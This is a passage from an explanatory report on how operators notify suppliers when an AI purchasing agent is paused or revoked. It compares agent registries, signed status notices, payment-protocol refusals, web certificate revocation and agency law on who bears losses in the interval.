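| Pushed event | The operator's login service | Nobody, once the supplier has registered | Seconds, or without limit if the message is lost | Registered recipients |
| Registry entry | Usually the agent's owner | Anyone considering a deal | Until the owner updates it | Everyone, if the registry is public |

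### Two registries with different gaps

Concordium's *CIS-8004* (2026) is a draft standard for registering agents on the Concordium blockchain. An agent's status is either active or revoked. Only the owner can revoke an agent, and may give a reason for doing so. The agent's entry then shows when it was revoked.

The standard defines no way to reactivate a revoked agent. An operator who revoked the purchasing agent at 14:00 and found at 14:30 that it was a false alarm would have to register the agent again under a new number. A careful operator would therefore not revoke a stopped agent until the cause was clear, and the registry would show the agent as active until then.

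Concordium also defines a quick query that returns true only if an agent exists and is active. It returns false for both a revoked agent and an unregistered number, so a mistyped number can look like a revocation. A supplier that gets "false" should request the full record, because that request returns an error if the agent does not exist. The owner can attach free-form data to the entry, such as "paused until 16:00", but nothing in the standard would lead suppliers' software to check for it.

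Concordium based its design on ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for finding and assessing agents. In the first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent's entry contains only an identifying number, a web domain and a blockchain address. A later text, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, adds a registration file with details such as the agent's name, description, image and contact points. Neither text defines a status or revocation field for agents. The later one has a command for revoking feedback, but it only lets a customer withdraw a review.

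The gap appears to have partly closed since. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library that reads these files, lists a field for whether the agent is currently active. The library sets the field to true if the file omits it, so an agent whose owner has never considered the question counts as active. The field is also only true or false, so it can't distinguish a pause from a permanent withdrawal.

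The ERC-8004 standard still seems to lack a revocation mechanism. In May 2026 Concordium listed "native revocation" as one of its differences from ERC-8004. In the developer forum thread *ERC-8004*, one participant told another that the standard "doesn't prescribe a revocation mechanism", so each project has to decide what a change of key means for an agent's identity.

Concordium's registry can show that the purchasing agent has stopped permanently, but not that it has paused. The newer ERC-8004 file could show that the agent is inactive, but not for how long. Either way, the supplier would still have to ask what to do with the stock.

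### A sample notice

A short signed message can contain what those fields leave out. At 14:05 the operator might send this to the supplier:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent PA-7, Example Ltd |
| Status | Paused |
| Scope | Please refuse all new orders, changes to orders and payment instructions from this agent and its sub-agents. Our staff can still order as usual. |
| Takes effect | 3 December 2026, 14:00 UTC |
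| Open commitments | We will confirm or release your stock hold H-2207 by 14:45. If you have heard nothing by then, you may sell the stock. Orders that you accepted before 14:00 stand unless we contact you. |
| Next review | 16:00 UTC. We will send an update then, even if the agent is still paused. |
| Contact | Our purchasing desk, on the number you already have for our account |
| Issued | 3 December 2026, 14:05 UTC |
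| Signature | Example Ltd's key for notices, which the agent cannot use |

The line about open commitments is the most useful to the supplier because it settles what happens if nobody replies. With this notice, the supplier can sell to the buyer who arrives at 15:00 even if the operator's staff forget about the hold.

It is also the hardest line to write, because at 14:05 the operator doesn't know whether the agent placed its earlier orders properly. If an attacker placed some of them, promising that they all stand could be expensive. A more cautious operator could ask the supplier not to ship anything before 15:00, which is reasonable for printer paper but less so for fresh food.

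The time of effect is five minutes earlier than the time of issue. A supplier that accepted an order at 14:02 had no way of knowing about the stop, and a later section covers who pays for that order. Recording both times at least shows which orders fall between them.

The contact line gives no phone number because a forger would include a false one. A forged stop notice could cut a company off from its suppliers, and a forged resumption notice could let an attacker back in. The operator should therefore sign notices with a key that the agent has never held, and suppliers need the matching public key in advance.

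The notice doesn't explain why the agent stopped, because the supplier can protect itself without knowing why, and an attacker who read the reason might learn what the operator had discovered. The Agent Status Protocol similarly bars sensitive data from the reasons attached to a change of status. An operator who also publishes a general notice can limit it to the agent, the status, the scope and the times, and send the reference for the held stock only to that supplier.

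If 16:00 passes without an update, the supplier should keep treating the agent as paused until it receives a signed notice that the agent has resumed. The missed deadline is a reason to phone the purchasing desk.

To send these notices, the operator needs to know who is waiting. The list of unfinished work from an orderly pause can supply the names.

### How old a status may be

Suppose an order arrives at 14:04 with the purchasing agent's valid signature. The signature shows that someone used the agent's key and that nobody has altered the order since. It can't show whether the operator has withdrawn the agent's authority in the meantime. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, require either a live check or a signed status that is recent enough. They are executives of ChainIT, which is developing a commercial system of this kind. Their test for a saved status is:

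current time − time when the issuer signed the status ≤ the smaller of two limits

One limit depends on the risk of the transaction, and the other comes from the organisation's own policy. A list's age is counted from when the issuer signs it, because copies can sit in storage before they are downloaded. If the issuer signed a list at 13:59 and the supplier downloaded an old copy at 14:10, a 15-minute limit expires at 14:14. Counting from the download would extend it to 14:25.

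Blackburn and colleagues sort transactions into three levels of risk. The time limits in the last column are examples of what the supplier might choose.

| Risk | Typical transaction | Evidence needed | Example limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small, reversible, with a known party and normal behaviour | A saved, signed status | 15 minutes |
| Standard | An ordinary payment to a vendor, within agreed limits | A more recent status, with a live check if it is close to its limit | 5 minutes |
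| High | A new party, a changed destination, a large sum or an irreversible payment | A live check | No saved status |

Suppose the supplier holds a status signed at 13:58 that shows the agent as active. At 14:04, when that status is six minutes old, someone using the agent's key places three orders. The first is a $40 repeat order for returnable goods. The supplier accepts it, a mistake it can probably undo. The second is an ordinary $400 order. The status is too old for an order of this kind, so the supplier downloads a new copy, sees the pause and refuses. The third is for $3,000 of goods to a new address. It requires a live check, and the supplier refuses it too.

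The limit therefore also determines how long a stopped agent can keep trading with that supplier. With a 15-minute limit, the supplier can accept low-risk orders for almost 15 minutes after the stop. The issuer has to sign new lists at least that often, even when nothing has changed, or suppliers will find every copy too old.

Some old statuses are more reliable than others. A permanent revocation stays true however old the record is. But an agent last listed as "active" may have stopped since, and one last listed as "paused" may have resumed. A supplier that relies on the old status can lose its goods in the first case but only a sale in the second, so there is good reason to set a stricter age limit for "active".

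A recent signature doesn't guarantee that the underlying facts are recent. If a program re-signs the list every five minutes, the new signature shows only that nobody has recorded a stop. Blackburn and colleagues therefore require a separate age test for each supporting fact, such as the result of a sanctions check.

When the supplier can't get a recent enough status, it should treat the agent's authority as unknown. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a design for an open network of agents, recommends suspending sensitive actions in that case, or returning "indeterminate". Each result should also include the source of the status, when it was observed and how fresh it is. For the supplier, suspending an action might mean setting the goods aside without shipping them. As with short leases, a fault in one status service can then hold up every agent that depends on it.

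### What a live check costs

A live check delays each transaction. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a national registry in which a counterparty could check an AI-run company's credentials. They expect each check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds, but this is a rough estimate because they cite general figures on broadband delays and the registry doesn't exist yet.

Even a 300-millisecond wait hardly matters for an order of printer paper that takes two days to arrive. For a supplier that received 2,000 agent orders a day, the waits would total between 200 and 600 seconds a day.

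Delegation makes checks slower. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* describes a way to revoke authority at any level of a chain of agents, but the delay grows with the depth of the chain. At the speed Arbel and colleagues expect, checking three levels one after another would take a supplier 0.3 to 0.9 seconds.

Live checks are harder to justify for very small payments. If an agent made 1,000 typical x402 payments of half a cent each, one after another, live checks would add 100 to 300 seconds to protect about $5. A status saved for a few minutes is good enough for these payments, perhaps with a cap on the total a seller accepts between checks.

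The proposal for capability tokens also considers having them expire after about five minutes. Like a short lease, this would spare the seller a lookup. But an expired token doesn't show whether the operator has paused the agent, revoked its authority or lost its network connection, so a seller holding stock still needs a notice.

Live checks also show the registry who is trading with whom, because it sees every query. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of web certificates, had a similar problem. It shut down its live status service in August 2025, mainly because the queries could reveal which websites people were visiting, and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. A supplier can get much of the same privacy by using a signed list for routine orders and making live checks only for large or unusual ones.

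## The case for letting a refused transaction be the notice

A supplier that isn't told about the stop will still find out if the agent tries to pay, because the payment will fail. Opponents of status signals would give suppliers no other notice.

A refused payment can serve as notice that an agent has stopped. The operator tells the wallet provider or card issuer about the stop directly, and the provider or issuer checks each payment just before money would move. The operator doesn't need a list of suppliers, and suppliers don't need to subscribe to anything, so a refusal works even with a shop the agent found that morning. A separate signal can go wrong in more ways, because a supplier may never read it or may rely on an old copy, an attacker may forge it, and a competitor may learn something from it.

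### How AP2 refuses a purchase

When an agent buys on its own under AP2, several parties check its authority:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, a record of the goods and price that commits it to filling the order.
2. The agent signs its closed mandates and sends the one for payment to the credential provider. If the mandate passes, the provider issues a payment token.
3. The agent sends the token and the other mandate to the merchant, which checks that the goods are ones the agent may buy.
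4. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires whoever checks a mandate to return a signed receipt, whether it accepts or rejects. The receipt identifies the mandate by its hash, a short code computed from its contents, and gives the result as "success" or "error". An error receipt also contains a code, and the protocol defines four:

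| Error code | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid credential | The mandate fails verification | Nothing, because the error is final |
| Invalid mandate | The mandate does not approve this action | Nothing, because the error is final |
| Unresolved constraint | The checker doesn't recognise a limit, or can't confirm that the purchase respects it | The user can approve the purchase directly |
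| Mandates not supported | The checker does not accept mandates for this action | The user can buy in the ordinary way |

None of these means that the agent is paused, revoked or out of money. The receipt has room for a free-text explanation, so a credential provider could write "paused until 16:00" there, but other companies would have no reason to make their software check for it.

AP2's checks don't cover whether anyone has withdrawn the mandate either. They verify the chain of signatures, confirm that the closed mandate keeps the terms of the open one, and test each constraint. However, IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2024), which defines the credential format AP2 uses, describes an optional lookup of a credential's status, and AP2 allows mandates to include any field from that format. A company could therefore point its mandates to a status list, but it would have to persuade merchants to consult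 the list.

As a result, an hour-long mandate that the user approved at 13:30 still passes all three steps at 14:10, and the refusal has to come from the credential provider or card issuer.

### Who receives the refusal

If the credential provider refuses, AP2 requires it to send the error receipt to the shopping agent. It doesn't have to send one to the merchant, which by then has signed a checkout and is waiting for a token. So the notice goes to the agent that the operator has just stopped, and if the operator has killed the program, there may be nothing to receive it.

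What the merchant sees depends on how the operator stopped the agent. The table also draws on the *AP2 Mandates Extension* of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for the merchant's side of an agent's purchase.

| How the operator stops the purchase | Who refuses | What the merchant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Takes away the agent's signing key | Nobody, because the agent can't present a mandate | A checkout that nobody completes |
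| Tells the credential provider to refuse | The credential provider | A checkout that nobody completes |
| Lets the mandate expire | The merchant, if the agent still presents it | An "expired" error |
| Freezes the card after the token is issued | The card issuer | A failed payment |

Under UCP, an abandoned checkout expires after six hours by default. If the agent opened one at 13:55, a merchant might hold goods for it until 19:55. UCP adds seven error codes, and the one that comes closest to describing a stop is the code for an expired mandate.

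A refusal can even prompt another attempt. To prevent double spending, AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection receipt for the previous purchase. Once it has the receipt, the agent can try another shop. This is sensible when a seller is out of stock, but it also means that an agent that has gone wrong may try one merchant after another, even if each refuses it.

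More precise codes are possible. Basis Theory's *Errors and Recovery*, the documentation for a commercial agent-payment service, lists separate errors for an expired allowance and a request that exceeds the amount available. A code for "paused" would be a small addition to AP2, although the merchant would also need a copy of the receipt.

Better codes wouldn't settle what happens to earlier orders. Each receipt refers to a single mandate, so a refusal at 14:10 doesn't show whether the $1,200 order from that morning stands.

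### Most registry entries are placeholders

Opponents of status signals can also point out that people neglect public records about agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every ERC-8004 registration on three blockchains from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
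| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Updated more than a day after registration | 0.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed a service. Xiong and colleagues call these services "live", but they counted the listings and did not test whether the services responded. The share of agents that a supplier could reach may be lower.

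The last row matters most for emergency stops. A status field is useful only if the owner changes it when the agent stops, and hardly any owners changed their entries after the first day. An entry marked "active" would usually show only that someone had registered the agent, not that it was still running.

But many of these entries were never meant to be working agents. Almost half of Ethereum's registrations came from transactions that created several at once, including one that created 182. A company that buys paper every week has far more reason to keep its status current than someone who registered 182 placeholders. The study is good evidence against trusting an unfamiliar entry in an open registry, but it has little bearing on a signed message from a customer the supplier already knows.

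### Revocation of web certificates

Web engineers have decades of experience in telling strangers that a credential is no longer good. A website proves its identity with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority revokes the certificate, and browsers then need to stop accepting it.

For years a browser could check a certificate's status with the authority that issued it, through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If no answer came, browsers generally loaded the page anyway, because otherwise a fault at one authority would have blocked every site that used that authority. This made the check weak against an attacker who could intercept a visitor's traffic to impersonate a website, because that attacker could usually block the status query too.

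The checks could also cause trouble without an attack. In November 2020, a slow Apple server left many Mac users unable to open their programs normally because their computers kept waiting for a reply. In *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025*, security researcher Helme cites this incident as one reason the protocol should have ended sooner.

Live checks also exposed people's browsing, which is the main reason Let's Encrypt gave them up. Aas (2025) says in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who had visited which site, but it could have retained some by accident or been legally forced to collect them. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak in 2025.

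Let's Encrypt stopped putting the service's address in new certificates more than 90 days before the closure, so every certificate that pointed there had expired by then. Aas (2024), in *Intent to End OCSP Service*, had predicted that websites and their visitors would not be affected but that some other software might be. Google Trust Services, however, postponed the end of its own service to 1 May 2026 because customers had asked for more time to stop relying on it (*OCSP Support Update*, 2025).

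Local lists of revoked certificates and shorter certificate lifetimes have largely replaced live checks. Browser makers condense the authorities' revocation lists and push them to users' computers, so a browser can check a site without disclosing it to anyone. Chrome's list covers selected revocations, while Firefox's is meant to cover nearly all of them. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last about six days, and industry rules will cut the maximum to 47 days by March 2029. A short lifetime limits the damage if a browser misses a revocation, because the certificate soon expires.

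This history is a strong argument against making every supplier query a central service before each order. It gives less support to relying on refusal alone, because browser makers kept distributing revocations and changed only the method. A browser can refuse a revoked certificate only if it has received the revocation. Similarly, a supplier that accepts orders on account can refuse a stopped agent's order only if it knows the agent has stopped, and nobody else can refuse the order because no bank or wallet provider checks it.

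Suppliers may also be more willing than browser makers were to wait when a status check fails. A browser that blocked pages whenever a status server was down would have lost users to one that didn't, but a supplier about to ship $3,000 of goods on credit has good reason to wait ten minutes for an answer.

### What a notice can give away

#### Warning the attacker

An attacker who has copied the purchasing agent's logins and learns that the agent is paused can hurry to use whatever still works, such as an account with a supplier that doesn't yet know about the pause. If the operator sends no notice, the attacker might remain unaware while the operator finds and closes those accounts.

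But a refusal also warns the attacker, at the next attempted purchase. If the agent buys every few minutes, withholding notices delays that warning by only a few minutes. The delay is longer if the attacker uses the logins once a week. In either case, the operator should cut off the money and credentials first and send notices afterwards.

#### Looking short of money

A supplier that receives its third pause notice in a month may ask for payment in advance. A competitor that can follow the agent's status might draw conclusions from the pauses.

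Saying nothing can alarm suppliers more than a notice that the agent is paused and staff can still place orders, because a declined payment suggests to most suppliers that the customer has run out of money.

#### False reports about a rival's agent

A competitor could fake a stop notice, and Aviv and colleagues list agent registries among the places where someone could attack an AP2 purchase. Nobody seems to have measured false stop notices, but Xiong and colleagues studied a similar problem, false ratings in ERC-8004's reputation registry.

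The registry lets almost anyone rate an agent and sets practically no limit on the score. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating can move the average to any target *t*:

rating needed = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Submitting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

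This attack works on a plain average of all ratings. The standard warns against using one and expects users to choose which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues found that this protection was mostly missing in practice because systems for judging reviewers did not yet exist. A registry that accepted stop reports from anyone would have a similar problem, and a single believable false report might be enough for an attack.

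#### Reacting before an expected halt

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a model in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, which can push prices towards the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known example is from China in January 2016, when a new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in a main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the index reached the 7% limit within a few minutes of trading resuming after the first halt, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Prices might have kept falling without the rule, so the episode doesn't prove that it caused the rush to sell. Studies of other markets have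 had mixed results.

An agent's counterparties could behave similarly if they expected a stop. A merchant with an approved card payment might capture it early, and a seller with standing permission to draw from the agent's wallet might withdraw as much as it could. One company's purchasing agent is unlikely to set off a panic, because its suppliers don't compete to sell the same asset before the price drops. Still, an operator has little to gain from publishing warnings such as "under review" or the exact spending rate that triggers a stop. If the operator cuts off the money before sending a notice, counterparties have less left to rush to collect.

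### Notices that reveal less

Most of these harms come from telling everyone. The operator can write only to suppliers with outstanding business, a handful of companies in the 14:00 example. Signing each notice, as in the sample notice to the supplier, protects against forgery. Letting suppliers download a status list hides which agent they are checking.

Another design turns the absence of a recent notice into a refusal. In IETF's *OAuth Status Assertions* (2024), a draft standard, the issuer gives the holder of a credential a time-stamped proof that the credential is still valid, and the holder presents it to the other party. Applied to the purchasing agent, this could work as follows:

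1. Every five minutes the operator's identity service gives the agent a new proof.
2. The agent attaches the latest proof to each order.
3. The supplier checks the signature and the time, without contacting anyone.
4. At 14:00 the service stops issuing proofs, and by 14:05 suppliers refuse the agent's orders.

The supplier doesn't have to search for a notice, the issuer doesn't learn who is trading with whom, and an attacker with the agent's key can't make a new proof. Refusal then works for orders on account as well as for payments. But the method doesn't help a supplier waiting for an order that never comes.

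### One-off purchases and open commitments

A refusal is enough when the counterparty commits no resources before the payment check, but it is a poor substitute for a notice when the counterparty has already started work, set goods aside or turned away other customers.

| Dealing with the agent | When a refusal would arrive | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A half-cent payment to read a web page | Before the site delivers anything | Yes |
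| The $400 order, not yet sent | At checkout, if the agent gets that far | Yes, unless the seller has reserved the goods |
| A monthly payment for a regular delivery | Up to a month after the stop | Only if the supplier prepares nothing in advance |
| Goods shipped now against a payment dated four weeks ahead | Perhaps four weeks later | No |
| The stock on hold until 17:00 | Perhaps never | No |
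| The $1,200 order, paid but not shipped | Never, because the payment has gone through | No |

AP2 supports both monthly and future-dated payments, so these delays can arise in ordinary use. The stock on hold is the clearest case for a notice. The agent has no payment to make before 17:00, so no refused payment can warn the supplier in time to save its $120 sale.

A supplier that doesn't expect notices could get a refusal sooner by charging a small fee for the hold, say 10 cents every half hour. If the agent had paid at 13:45, its next payment would fail at 14:15, and the supplier could offer the stock to the buyer who arrives at 15:00. A payment can also fail because of a network fault, so the supplier should contact the operator before selling the stock.

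## Who bears the loss between the stop and the notice

Notice of a stop takes time to reach suppliers, however the operator sends it, and a supplier may ship goods in the meantime. Suppose the purchasing agent places a $600 order on account for the stock on hold at 13:58. The operator stops the agent at 14:00, the supplier ships at 14:20, and notice of the stop arrives at 14:45. The company may not want the goods, but the supplier did nothing wrong by shipping them.

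Courts have long dealt with a similar problem when a dismissed employee or broker keeps making deals. They decide these cases by distinguishing actual from apparent authority.

### Actual and apparent authority

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An agent's authority can be actual or apparent, and the difference is whose reasonable belief counts (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025). An agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. It has apparent authority if the other party to the deal reasonably believes it is authorised and that belief can be traced to the principal's own words or conduct.

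Higgins's *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions* gives the example of a collector who authorises a friend to bid up to £75 for a table at an auction and writes to tell the auctioneers. The day before the sale, the collector buys a similar table elsewhere and writes to the friend to withdraw the instructions, but doesn't tell the auctioneers. The friend bids anyway and gets the table for £40. The friend no longer had any authority, but the collector still has to pay. An operator who revokes an agent's credentials without telling its suppliers is in much the same position as the collector.

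The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, states in section 3.11 that the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. A direct notice is the surest way to end that belief. A declined payment is probably not enough, because the other party may take it for a shortage of money.

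Another rule, in section 2.05, can make a company liable even if it never presented anyone as its agent. It applies if the company carelessly led a supplier to believe that a deal was on the company's account, or knew the supplier believed this and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The supplier must also have justifiably relied on the belief and been harmed by doing so. An operator therefore has a legal reason to warn suppliers when a thief may be using the agent's login.

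### The boots and shoes in Drew v Nunn

The English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879) shows how strict the rule can be. A husband had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy on credit and that he would pay. He later became mentally ill, and while he was in an institution she ordered boots and shoes and didn't pay for them. After the husband recovered, the trader sued him for the price and won, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

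As Higgins recounts, the three judges agreed on the result but gave different reasons. Brett thought the husband's illness had ended the wife's authority, but that when one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should be the one whose representation led to it. Cotton didn't decide whether her authority had ended, because the husband was liable either way until the trader had notice. Bramwell thought an illness of this severity had not ended her authority.

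The husband hadn't chosen to end his wife's authority and was in no condition to warn anyone. An operator whose network fails just after a stop could therefore expect little sympathy for being unable to send notices. But the case is an imperfect guide because it depended partly on the marriage law of the time. The wife couldn't make a binding contract, so the court couldn't make her pay instead.

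A human agent who acts after their authority has ended can often be made to pay for the counterparty's loss. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors defended a lawsuit for a client without knowing that he had lost his mental capacity. The Court of Appeal held that their authority had ended and ordered them to pay the other side's costs. Under English law, anyone who acts for another implicitly promises that they have authority to do so, and they are liable if they don't, even if they honestly believed they did.

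An AI agent has no money of its own to pay such a claim. If the law doesn't bind the company to a deal, the supplier may have nobody to recover from, except perhaps the firm that provided the agent.

### Notice under the UNIDROIT Principles and German law

The UNIDROIT Principles are model rules for international commercial contracts, written by an intergovernmental institute in Rome. They are not binding by themselves, but companies can adopt them in a contract. Under Article 2.2.10, in UNIDROIT's *Authority of Agents*, the end of an agent's authority has no effect on a third party unless the third party knew or should have known of it. The same rule covers restrictions added later, so it fits a pause or a lower spending limit as well as a permanent revocation.

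The official comment gives two examples of public notice. In the first, a company announces in a local newspaper that a manager can act for it, and later announces in the same newspaper that the manager no longer can. The later announcement is sufficient notice to all its customers in that city. In the second example, a sales representative keeps taking orders from a regular customer after the company goes bankrupt. The legally required publicity about the bankruptcy does not by itself affect that customer.

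Germany's civil code, the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, connects the end of authority even more closely to the way the principal announced it:

- If the principal told the supplier directly, the agent's authority lasts until the principal tells the supplier that it has ended (section 170).
- If the principal announced it, by a special message or a public advertisement, it lasts until the principal withdraws the announcement in the same manner (section 171).
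- If the principal gave the agent a written power of attorney and the agent showed it to the supplier, it lasts until the agent returns the document or the principal declares it void (section 172).

None of these protects a supplier who knew, or ought to have known, that the authority had ended (section 173).

A signed AP2 mandate resembles the written power of attorney. But the agent can't meaningfully return a digital file that others may have copied, and AP2 has no standard step for declaring a mandate void. It is unclear whether a German court would apply section 172 to such a mandate.

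| | When the agent can no longer bind the principal | A public notice that the supplier never read |
|---|---|---|
| US Restatement | When the supplier can't reasonably believe that the agent is still authorised | Counts only if it makes the belief unreasonable |
| UNIDROIT Principles | When the supplier knows or ought to know | Can be enough if it appears where the principal announced the authority |
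| German civil code | When the principal gives notice in the required way, or the supplier knows or ought to know | Enough if it withdraws a public announcement in the same manner |

UNIDROIT also lets an agent whose authority has ended do what is necessary to protect the principal. For example, an agent that has just bought perishable goods may still store or resell them. This rule is sensible for a trusted broker, but the operator of an AI agent would do better to leave this work to the separate controller described earlier.

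### How far the rules apply to software

The Restatement describes agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) note that software doesn't consent and that the penalties used to discipline human agents have no effect on it.

The rules also produce odd results when applied literally. Under the Restatement, a principal's revocation of actual authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it. An operator who sets the budget to zero at the wallet provider may never tell the agent, and it isn't clear what would count as notice to a program. A court would probably pay more attention to what the operator did and what the supplier could reasonably believe.

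In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents. They instead use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as setting the limits of an agent's authority and letting third parties know whom it represents. Part of their solution relies on the programming interfaces through which agents reach other companies' systems, because an interface can block an action whatever the agent attempts. This could prevent some losses after a stop, but a court would still need a rule for those that occur.

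A simpler approach treats whatever the system does as the operator's own act. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) attribute an automated decision to the system's operator. Jack Balkin, a legal scholar quoted by Arbel and colleagues, argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among people when AI systems cause injuries or create benefits.

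Courts have also been unwilling to let a company disclaim responsibility for its software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, as Desai and Riedl recount. The chatbot had not been stopped, however, so the case doesn't settle what happens after a stop.

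For an order that the purchasing agent sends after 14:00, agency law and direct attribution would usually lead to the same result, because the supplier has received an apparently genuine order from the company's own system. The results could differ if the supplier had reason to suspect a stop. Whether the supplier reasonably believed the order was authorised matters under agency law but not under a bare rule of attribution, so under that rule the company would have to find a defence elsewhere in contract law. Direct attribution also doesn't obviously cover an order from a thief, since the thief's program isn't the company's system.

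Arbel and colleagues think that dividing duties among humans won't be enough as AI agents become more independent. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI systems. An action would legally count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. If a revoked certificate counted as no certificate, an order sent after the revocation would not bind the company, and a supplier that filled the order without knowing of the revocation could lose its goods. The proposal would need its own rule about notice.

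In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) completed a model law on automated contracting, which countries can adopt to govern contracts made by software. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes it as a high-level framework for recognising such contracts and attributing them to someone. Attribution identifies whose order it was, but it doesn't by itself determine when a supplier should stop relying on a deactivated system.

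The European Law Institute adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). It is now working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms for dealings between businesses and with consumers. A clause on deactivation would fit well in those terms, because two companies can agree on exactly when deactivation takes effect more easily than a court can infer it.

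### A contract that covers the interval

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes such an agreement and software to carry it out. It accepts that revoking an agent's actual authority doesn't end its apparent authority, and argues that ordinary notice is too slow for an agent with many counterparties.

In the proposed system, every company has a checkpoint that examines an agent's credential before accepting anything from it. A stop would work as follows:

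1. The operator's control system records the revocation and pushes it to the agent's own checkpoint.
2. A shared network carries it to the checkpoints of the agent's counterparties.
3. Each checkpoint refuses the agent from the moment the revocation arrives.
4. The system records when the operator revoked the authority, when the news reached each checkpoint and what each one refused afterwards.
5. A public registry then shows the agent as revoked.

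If the message never reaches a supplier, the supplier stops accepting the credential when it expires, as with a lease.

The companies' contract can require the supplier to check every credential, and a supplier that ignored a failed check would struggle to show that it had reasonably relied on the agent. The contract can also specify when a revocation counts as notice and who pays for losses before then. A liquidated damages clause could fix the amount in advance.

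#### Choosing the moment of notice

*Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that a revocation sent through the network could count as notice from the time it is recorded. That is fair if the revocation has reached the supplier by then. But if the message never arrives, the supplier would still count as notified under the contract, even though its own system showed the agent as active.

A fairer clause would count time from when the revocation reaches the supplier's checkpoint. The operator would then bear losses caused by slow delivery, which gives it a reason to send notices quickly and check that they arrived. The clause could also treat a revocation as received if it was blocked through the supplier's fault, so that the supplier can't gain by switching its checkpoint off.

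Under this design, if the contract gives the other side time to remedy a breach, the revocation takes effect only after that period ends. This is reasonable for a late delivery, but an agent under an attacker's control could keep trading until then. The contract should exempt emergency stops from such periods.

#### Notice to strangers

A contract can't bind a supplier that never signed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* leaves open whether a revocation in a public registry would count as notice to such suppliers, and concludes that this depends on legislation.

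Without new legislation, a court might draw on UNIDROIT's examples and the German code to approach the question. If the operator had used the registry to announce what the agent could do, and suppliers relied on that entry, there is a good argument that a change to the same entry counts as notice. If the supplier knew the agent only from e-mails and months of paid invoices, an unread registry entry seems more like the official publicity about a bankruptcy. The argument for treating it as notice would be stronger if checking the registry became normal practice in the trade, because a supplier that skipped the check would find it harder to claim it had acted reasonably.

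#### Commercial interests and missing tests

The people who wrote the proposal have an interest in its adoption. They describe its two protocols as open to everyone but reserve the work on the detailed specifications for themselves. The paper also cites a provisional patent application for enforcing legal terms on a device's own hardware, which the company LexChip filed in Australia, with a US counterpart. Whoever holds any resulting patent could profit if the hardware became standard. The paper lists testing among its open questions, so there is no evidence yet of how quickly revocations would arrive.

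### The goods shipped at 14:20

The agent sent the $600 order at 13:58, when it still had actual authority. Stopping the agent two minutes later did not withdraw the order, just as dismissing an employee doesn't cancel letters they have already posted. The supplier therefore doesn't need to rely on apparent authority, unless the agent had already gone beyond its instructions by 13:58.

An order is usually an offer, which the supplier can often accept by shipping the goods. The supplier had already shipped when the notice arrived at 14:45, so the company very probably owes the $600.

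An earlier notice might have worked in some countries but not in others. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a buyer can generally withdraw an offer until the seller accepts it, so a notice at 14:05 that clearly cancelled the order would probably have worked. Under the German code, an offer normally binds the buyer once it arrives, for as long as the buyer could expect to wait for an answer. A withdrawal has to arrive before the offer or at the same time, so even 14:05 would have been too late. If the supplier had promised to keep its own offer open until 17:00, the agent's message may have completed the contract on arrival in either system.

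The outcome is less certain if the order went out after the stop. Suppose the agent had left the order in a queue that the operator missed, and the supplier received it at 14:10 and shipped at 14:20. The table compares the two orders. In the second row, the operator updates a public registry at 14:01, but the supplier never checks it.

| | Order sent at 13:58 | Order sent at 14:10 |
|---|---|---|
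| No notice before 14:45 | The company very probably pays | The company probably pays if it had let the agent order before |
| Registry entry that nobody read | The company very probably pays, because the entry doesn't cancel the order | Unsettled, but the company probably pays if the supplier had no reason to look |
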